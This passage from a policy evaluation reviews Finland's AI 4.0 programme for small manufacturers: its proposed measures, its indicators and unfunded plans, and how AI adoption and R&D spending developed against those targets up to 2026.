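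An agent could also refer a company to a peer group, where SMEs would compare their digital projects and learn from each other's mistakes. The steering group argued that companies listen to other companies and need their support and example. The first programme's AI accelerator had worked in a similar way and, according to the steering group, had continued after its project funding ended.

A development forum would help companies navigate the many services on offer. This scaled back the December 2021 plan, in which the ministry would have appointed a permanent national coordinator, perhaps within Business Finland or VTT, that could have paid for advisers and run a single point of contact for SMEs. The forum would only bring companies and service providers together, and the group stated that the forum should not provide services itself.

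For heavier computing, companies could use LUMI, a European supercomputer in Kajaani that CSC operates. 20% of its capacity was reserved for companies, although the group did not say how much of that share Finnish companies could expect. Capacity was probably not the main obstacle, since companies used CSC's high-performance systems for only a few projects a year, according to the second interim report. The measure was therefore mostly a campaign in which Business Finland and CSC would publicise companies' experiences and the expert help available.

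The data economy programme would give companies advice, tools and incentives to try out business models based on industrial data, and prepare them to join European "data spaces", in which organisations exchange data under shared rules. In April 2021 the group illustrated the idea with an invented company, Data Platform Ltd, which connected forest machine makers with their subcontractors and cut the machines' downtime by a quarter. At that time the group wanted more than 1,000 SMEs a year to take part in developing data-based business, but by 2022 it wanted only "more" SMEs to join the programme.

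The proposal for an "AI Envoy" was unusually specific. Finland would ask the European Commission to create a high-level post under the next commissioner for industry or the digital market, and would try to have a Finn appointed. The envoy would encourage companies across Europe to use AI. It would be easy to check whether the post was created and given to a Finn, but the decision belonged to the Commission. It is also unclear how much a Finnish envoy working for the whole EU could help small manufacturers in Finland.

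A roundtable would oversee the plan after the programme ended in spring 2023. Its members would come from industry, employers' organisations, trade unions, research, education, funding bodies and ministries, and a secretariat would support them. They would anticipate changes in industry, monitor progress and press for action where it stalled. Lintilä had asked for actions for the current government's term. But the plan appeared only about six months before the programme ended, so the next government would have to do most of the work.

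The group gave the roundtable no budget and no authority over the bodies that had funding. Finland already had a coordination group for digitalisation, and other bodies had proposed similar forums. The first programme had also ended by calling for a monitoring group of public and private representatives, and the new proposal did not explain why a similar body would work better this time.

### The indicators

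The final report lists 20 indicators, but only five have a numerical target. For most of the others, the goal is simply an increase, such as more patent applications or more frequent mentions of Finland in EU reports. Two, on exports and the carbon handprint, are only to be monitored.

The most ambitious target was for public and private RDI spending on key technologies to grow by an average of 30% a year, which would raise it to about eight times its starting level between 2022 and 2030 (1.3⁸ ≈ 8.16). If Finland's total RDI spending grew by 5% a year, or about 48% over the same period, a 10% starting share for key technologies would rise to about 55%, and a 20% starting share would have to exceed 100%.

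In December 2021 the group applied the 30% target only to "edge AI", which runs on or near the device that collects the data. Eightfold growth is conceivable in such a small field. The group later extended the same rate to all six key technologies without explaining why. It also had no starting figure and proposed to compile one from the records of Business Finland, the Academy of Finland and others.

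The other four numerical targets were places in rankings:

| Ranking | Finland's place, according to the group | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Global Talent Competitiveness Index | 7th | Top three |
| Global AI Index, talent | 13th | Top five |
| DESI, companies' use of AI | 3rd | 3rd or better |
| World Economic Forum, Global Competitiveness Index | 8th | Top three |

A country's rank depends on what other countries do and on how the compilers define their terms. In December 2021 the group had ranked Finland 16th for AI talent, so the country rose three places in less than a year, before anyone could have carried out the plan.

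The target for companies' use of AI is even less informative. The second interim report ranked Finland 19th, counting companies that used at least two AI technologies, and set a target of sixth or better. The final report ranked Finland third, probably because the group switched to counting companies that used any AI. Finland was already third on that measure in 2020, so the final target required no improvement in rank. That year, 12% of Finnish companies with more than ten employees used AI, against an EU average of 7%.

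The target for the World Economic Forum ranking looks like a mistake. The Forum appears to have last published that ranking in 2019, when Finland was 11th, so Finland had no current ranking to improve on in 2022. The group may have meant the ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, which put Finland eighth that year.

The communications sub-group had produced better indicators in 2021. It planned to collect 50 to 60 stories of small manufacturers using new technology and to reach half of all SME owner-managers. It also wanted funding enquiries to rise by 30%, and a fifth of the owners it met to decide within a year to invest in production or apply for funding. The final report contains none of these targets. They were ambitious, but officials could have checked them within months and changed course if the campaign was failing.

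### The money

The final report gives no budget for AI 4.0 and no cost for any of the eleven measures. The programme's small secretariat came from the ministry, Business Finland and VTT, and the think tank Demos Helsinki helped write its reports. To carry out the measures, the programme relied on money that other bodies controlled.

Business Finland was the most important of these. Its Sustainable Manufacturing programme was due to end in 2023, and the group asked it to fund a successor for at least five years but did not suggest an amount. According to the first interim report, Business Finland had given €112 million to 264 AI projects. That money came from AI Business, which began under the first programme, so it does not count as funding for AI 4.0.

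The group also looked for money to the EU's recovery fund and to Digital Europe, an EU programme for digital technology and skills. It wanted Business Finland to direct part of this money to test facilities for small manufacturers, but did not say how much. Under a draft plan for 2021 to 2027, more than 60% of Finland's money from the European Regional Development Fund would go to the priority "Innovative Finland". This covered research and support for SMEs in general, so it is impossible to tell how much would have gone to AI 4.0's aims.

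The clearest request was for European Digital Innovation Hubs, centres that help companies test and adopt new technology. Digital Europe would pay part of their costs if Finland paid the rest, and the second interim report put Finland's share at just under €15 million over seven years, or about €2.1 million a year. The 2017 steering group had asked for permanent increases in innovation funding, reaching €200 million a year. The AI 4.0 group wanted far faster growth in RDI spending but never worked out how much of it the state would pay.

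## Results measured against the targets

AI 4.0 ended in spring 2023 with eleven measures and no budget for them, and a new government under Petteri Orpo took office that June. Finland has since carried out much of the work that involved research facilities or EU institutions. There is far less evidence that it carried out the measures meant to reach individual small manufacturers, although reaching them was the programme's original purpose.

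### What became of the AI 4.0 measures

The clearest success is the national quantum strategy, which the steering group had asked the ministry to prepare. Finland adopted it in 2025 for the years up to 2035, according to the European Commission's *Digital Decade 2026 country report* (2026). Its main technical goal is a quantum computer with 1,000 "logical" qubits, units of quantum information with built-in error correction. VTT and the Finnish company IQM launched a 50-qubit machine in March 2025, and a 300-qubit one is due in 2027. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the state gave VTT €70 million for the larger machine. The government allocated that money in 2023, before the strategy existed, so the funding can be credited to AI 4.0 only to a limited extent.

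Companies also have access to more computing power. Finland still sets aside 20% of its supercomputing capacity for them. In 2025 the LUMI AI Factory, one of the EU's first centres for helping organisations develop AI, launched 13 services, including advice, training and computing time. These services are free for SMEs, start-ups and academic researchers. LUMI-AI, a successor to the LUMI supercomputer, should be ready by spring 2027. In March 2024 Finland committed up to €250 million to a bid to host a new European machine, about five times its €48 million share of LUMI's cost.

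It is less clear whether Finnish companies use this capacity. The steering group wanted domestic use of CSC's systems to grow, but the European Commission reports no usage figures. The Commission's main example of a company project on LUMI is TildeOpen, a language model built by the Latvian company Tilde. Extra capacity will not help small manufacturers much unless many more of them use it.

The data economy programme went ahead, but on a small scale. Because it has little money of its own, it guides six pilots that receive public funding or are preparing to apply for it. They cover transport, computing and data centres, construction, farming and forestry, textiles, and health and social care. Only the textile pilot is clearly in manufacturing. Business Finland has a separate Data Economy programme with up to €135 million for 2023 to 2027, but the OECD cautions that this sum covers much more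 than AI.

Finland has also founded its ELLIS institute, ELLIS Institute Finland. When the OECD surveyed EU governments in 2024, FCAI still hosted only a unit of the ELLIS network.

The post of AI Envoy does not seem to exist. However, Henna Virkkunen, a Finn, took a far more powerful position in December 2024, as the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. AI 4.0 probably had little to do with her appointment, because governments nominate commissioners and the Commission's president assigns their portfolios.

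Finland later acted in line with the call for a larger part in transatlantic technology talks. In June 2026 it joined a summit in Washington on AI and trusted supply chains, described in the Finnish government release *Suomi osallistuu tekoälyä ja luotettavia teknologiatoimitusketjuja käsittelevään Pax Silica-huippukokoukseen* (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). Two months earlier, its economy minister met Canada's AI minister in Ottawa, which led to the *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Europe's worries about depending on foreign technology would probably have pushed Finland in this direction anyway.

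The measures for small manufacturers are harder to trace. The OECD's list of Finnish AI initiatives includes neither digital agents nor an "Industry 5.0" programme, and the European Commission does not mention either in its account of support for SMEs. They may have continued under other names, but if so they were too small for either body to notice. Three related forms of help did appear:

- The state service centre for continuous learning buys training in AI applications for the staff of SMEs.
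- In 2025 Business Finland offered to pay 80% of the eligible costs when an SME works with researchers on a problem it cannot solve alone.
- Finland has four European Digital Innovation Hubs. The national contribution for 2023 to 2026 is €3.7 million, or about €0.9 million a year, less than half the yearly sum in the AI 4.0 group's plan.

The roundtable that was to oversee this work is also missing from the OECD's description of how Finland coordinates digital policy. The bodies listed there are a permanent coordination group of ministries, a ministerial working group, and a Digital Panel of outside members that the government set up in mid-2024. The panel did some of what the steering group had wanted from a roundtable, but its task was to advise on technology in general. Nobody appears to have been responsible for tracking the eleven measures.

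### The indicators

Companies' use of AI has risen sharply, but not while AI 4.0 was running. In spring 2021, 16% of companies with at least ten employees used AI, according to Statistics Finland's *Sixteen per cent of enterprises use artificial intelligence* (2021). Two years later, as the programme ended, the share was about 15%. It rose nine points to 24% in 2024, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 24 per cent used Artificial Intelligence technologies* (2024). It reached 38% in 2025 and 55% in spring 2026, according to *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), which the agency published under its Finnish name, Tilastokeskus.

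| Indicator | Starting value | Target | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 16% (2021) | 75% by 2030 | 55% (2026) |
| EU rank for companies' use of AI | 3rd (2021) | 3rd or better | 2nd (2025) |
| SMEs using AI | about 23% (2024) | No separate target | 36.4% (2025) |
| Large companies using AI | about 70% (2024) | No separate target | 79.4% (2025) |
| SMEs with very high digital intensity | 11.6% (2023) | No numerical target | 23.7% (2025) |
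| Research and development as a share of GDP | 2.7% (2017) | 4% by 2030 | 3.3% (2025) |
| RDI spending on key technologies | No baseline | Growth of 30% a year | Unknown |

The 75% target comes from Finland's roadmap for the EU's Digital Decade, a set of common goals for 2030, not from AI 4.0. Finland had expected to reach 35% in 2025 and did slightly better. AI 4.0 only required Finland to keep its place in the EU ranking. Finland has since moved up one place, and only Denmark was ahead in 2025, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

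Finnish SMEs are catching up with large companies (those with at least 250 employees, by Eurostat's definition) in using AI. In 2024 large companies were about three times as likely as SMEs to use it, and in 2025 they were about twice as likely. The table also shows digital intensity, which is measured by how many of a set of digital technologies a company uses. The share of Finnish SMEs at the highest level doubled in two years, but the EU average also doubled, from 4.4% to 9.1%.

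All the AI figures depend on what companies count as AI. Tilastokeskus gives respondents a broad definition that includes chatbots and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and it warns that the results are somewhat uncertain because the concept is difficult. A machine shop whose manager drafts letters with a chatbot can therefore count as a user, as can one that inspects every part with machine vision. The definition probably doesn't explain the first part of the rise, because CBS's *AI monitor* (2025), from the Dutch statistics office, could track the same seven AI technologies from 2021 to 2024. Comparisons between industries need more care, since Finland adopted a new industrial classification for the 2026 figures.

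The talent rankings that AI 4.0 also used as targets are too unstable to be good evidence of its effect.

Research and development spending has recovered from the cuts that worried the 2017 steering group. It was 2.7% of GDP in 2016 and 2017, the lowest share in a decade, and reached 3.3% (€9.3 billion) in 2025, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tutkimus- ja kehittämistoiminnan osuus bruttokansantuotteesta 3,3 % vuonna 2025* (2026). The share has lately risen by 0.1 percentage points a year. At that pace it would be 3.8% in 2030, just short of the 4% goal and close to its peak of 3.7% in 2009 and 2010.

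The state is paying for part of the increase in research and development spending, which grew by 4.7% in total in 2025. Its research budget for 2026 is €3.1 billion, about 9% more than the year before, according to Statistics Finland's *Government R&D funding in the state budget 2026*. This money covers every field of research, and a cross-party parliamentary group had pressed for it separately from the AI programmes. Nobody can check AI 4.0's target of 30% yearly growth in key technologies without a baseline, and the OECD found that Finland had trouble even estimating its public spending on AI.

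### Growth compared with the McKinsey scenarios

The economy has done worse than in either of McKinsey's scenarios for Finland. Xinhua's *Finland's economy slightly grows 0.2 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that GDP grew by 0.2% in 2025 after a period of stagnation. That left GDP about 3% above its 2017 level, or roughly 0.4% growth a year. In the scenario where Finland fell behind in AI, growth of 0.8% a year would have added 6.6% by 2025 (1.008⁸ ≈ 1.066). In the scenario of active adoption, GDP per person would have grown by about 27% (1.03⁸ ≈ 1.267). Finland's population also rose, so growth per person was even lower than GDP growth.

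A pandemic, the loss of trade with Russia and higher interest rates all hit the economy in these years, so the shortfall doesn't show that the strategy failed. But AI's effect has so far been too small to offset these shocks. To reach the level in the better scenario by 2030, GDP per person would have to grow by more than 7% a year from 2025.

The jobs forecasts are hard to judge for the same reason. Unemployment was 10.3% at the end of 2025, the highest rate in the EU, although part of the increase came from more people looking for work. According to the European Commission, the research institute ETLA found no link between exposure to AI and falling employment among people aged 22 to 30.

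Finland's use of AI also doesn't fit either scenario, because its companies have adopted AI quickly but mostly for efficiency. In a survey by the Confederation of Finnish Industries, EK (2026), three-quarters of responding member companies used AI or machine learning, and most of those used it to improve existing operations. Only 11% were creating new business with it. If McKinsey was right that new business is the main source of growth, a high adoption rate is weak evidence that the growth will come.

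### Whether the programmes caused the rise in AI use

There seems to be no audit or independent evaluation of either programme as a whole. The closest is Johannesson and colleagues' evaluation of AI Business, which had no comparison group. Raskulla's review covered only ethics. The OECD used a survey and interviews to describe what governments were doing, which helps trace measures but cannot show their effect.

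The European Commission judged that Finland had "fully addressed" its 2025 recommendation to strengthen the country's AI ecosystem, based partly on the growth in companies' use of AI. That reasoning assumes that policy caused the growth.

Generative AI is a more likely cause. AI use was flat for two years and rose sharply only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The kinds of AI companies use also fit this explanation. In 2026, 44% of Finnish companies used AI to analyse text, 35% to generate images, video or audio, and 29% to generate language or program code. Across the EU, the share of companies generating language with AI rose from 2.1% in 2023 to 5.4% in 2024, according to Eurostat figures published by EU Reporter. Companies can buy such tools by monthly subscription, without the data, specialists or long projects that both Finnish programmes had tried to supply.

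The share of Finns aged 16 to 89 who had used generative AI rose from 41% to 58% in a year, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026), and leisure was the most common purpose.

Industries outside AI 4.0's main target group also had large increases in AI use. In transport and storage, the share of companies using AI rose from 6% in 2021 to 36% in 2026. Manufacturing ranked below the top three industries in 2026 and above the bottom two.

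AI Business supported 216 organisations over its full duration. Finland has well over 10,000 companies with ten or more employees, so a rise of 17 percentage points in one year means at least 1,700 new users. Direct support can account for only a small part of the increase.

Sweden, the most useful comparison, adopted its first comprehensive AI strategy only in February 2026, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026), although it had already funded AI in other ways. Yet just under 25% of Swedish companies used AI in 2024, about the same as in Finland. In 2025 the Swedish share was 35.0%, according to Statistics Sweden's *Artificiell intelligens i Sverige 2025*, and the Finnish share was almost three percentage points higher. Any advantage that Finland's early start gave its companies was not visible in 2024 and was small in 2025.

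The share of Finnish companies using AI rose by 17 percentage points in 2026, while Germany's rose by 11, to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The programmes' public courses, peer groups and years of official encouragement may have made Finnish managers quicker to try the new tools. But Finland's economy was already unusually digital before 2017, which would produce the same pattern. Finnish companies were about twice as likely as the average EU company to use AI in 2021, and they still were in 2025. The gap grew from about 8 to 18 percentage points, but that happens whenever two shares grow at a similar rate from different starting points.

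Following individual companies would give better evidence. Researchers could link Business Finland's records to the statistics agency's company data, then compare firms that received funding with similar firms that narrowly missed it. Suppose AI use rose from 20% to 60% among the funded firms and from 20% to 50% among the others. The funding would account for about 10 of the 40 percentage points, and the general spread of AI would account for the rest.

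Separating the types of AI would also help. AI 4.0 aimed at uses such as robotics and industrial data, so if it had an effect, these should grow faster among Finnish industrial SMEs than among similar firms in Sweden or Denmark. Growth in the use of chatbots and image generators would be weak evidence. Written rules or guidance for using AI are another sign of deeper adoption. In 2026, Tilastokeskus found that 27% of Finnish companies had them, about half as many as used AI. The share was 68% among companies with at least 100 employees and 16% among those with 10 to 19.

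### What guides Finnish AI policy now

In late 2022, the government released the Digital Compass, Finland's main plan for digital policy to 2030. It covers skills, infrastructure, business and public services. The OECD found that the plan doesn't treat AI as a separate topic, although it builds on both earlier strategies and contains measures that should help AI spread. The plan has no budget of its own. The government told the OECD that it planned to include AI in later updates, and in 2025 it began a two-year project to coordinate AI policy and the data economy.

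Finland does not seem to have replaced the 2017 strategy with a new national AI strategy. Instead, the government has made separate decisions, some of them much larger than anything in the two programmes. The 2026 budget provides €1 billion for AI-related projects between 2026 and 2028, according to Computer Weekly. That is about €333 million a year. The 2017 steering group had requested €200 million a year in extra innovation funding, but the two sums may not cover the same kinds of spending.

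The largest change is in the public sector, where the government announced in June 2026 that public bodies would move to an AI-based way of working by 2031, with the aim of raising productivity by 20%. The change will affect about 700,000 employees, according to the Taiwanese news site TechNews (*芬蘭公部門 2031 年前全面導入 AI，70 萬員工受衝擊*, 2026). Juha Majanen, the finance ministry's most senior official, leads the work. Unlike most of the 2017 key actions, this plan has a numerical target and a deadline. AuroraAI, the previous attempt to change public services with AI, ran into laws on sharing personal data, which the new plan will also have to deal with.

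The advice on business has changed less. The Digital Panel published its final report in June 2026. Valtioneuvosto's *Digipaneelin loppuraportti* (2026), the government's announcement of the report, says that Finland must turn its strong position in digitalisation into economic growth. The AI 4.0 group started from much the same problem in 2020. Also in June 2026, the Research and Innovation Council, which the prime minister chairs, called for more support for adopting innovations alongside higher research funding, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Tutkimus- ja innovaationeuvosto* (2026).

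In September 2026 President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an international appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control, a subject that barely featured in either Finnish programme. By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including Finland's prime minister, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a release from the Finnish president's office.
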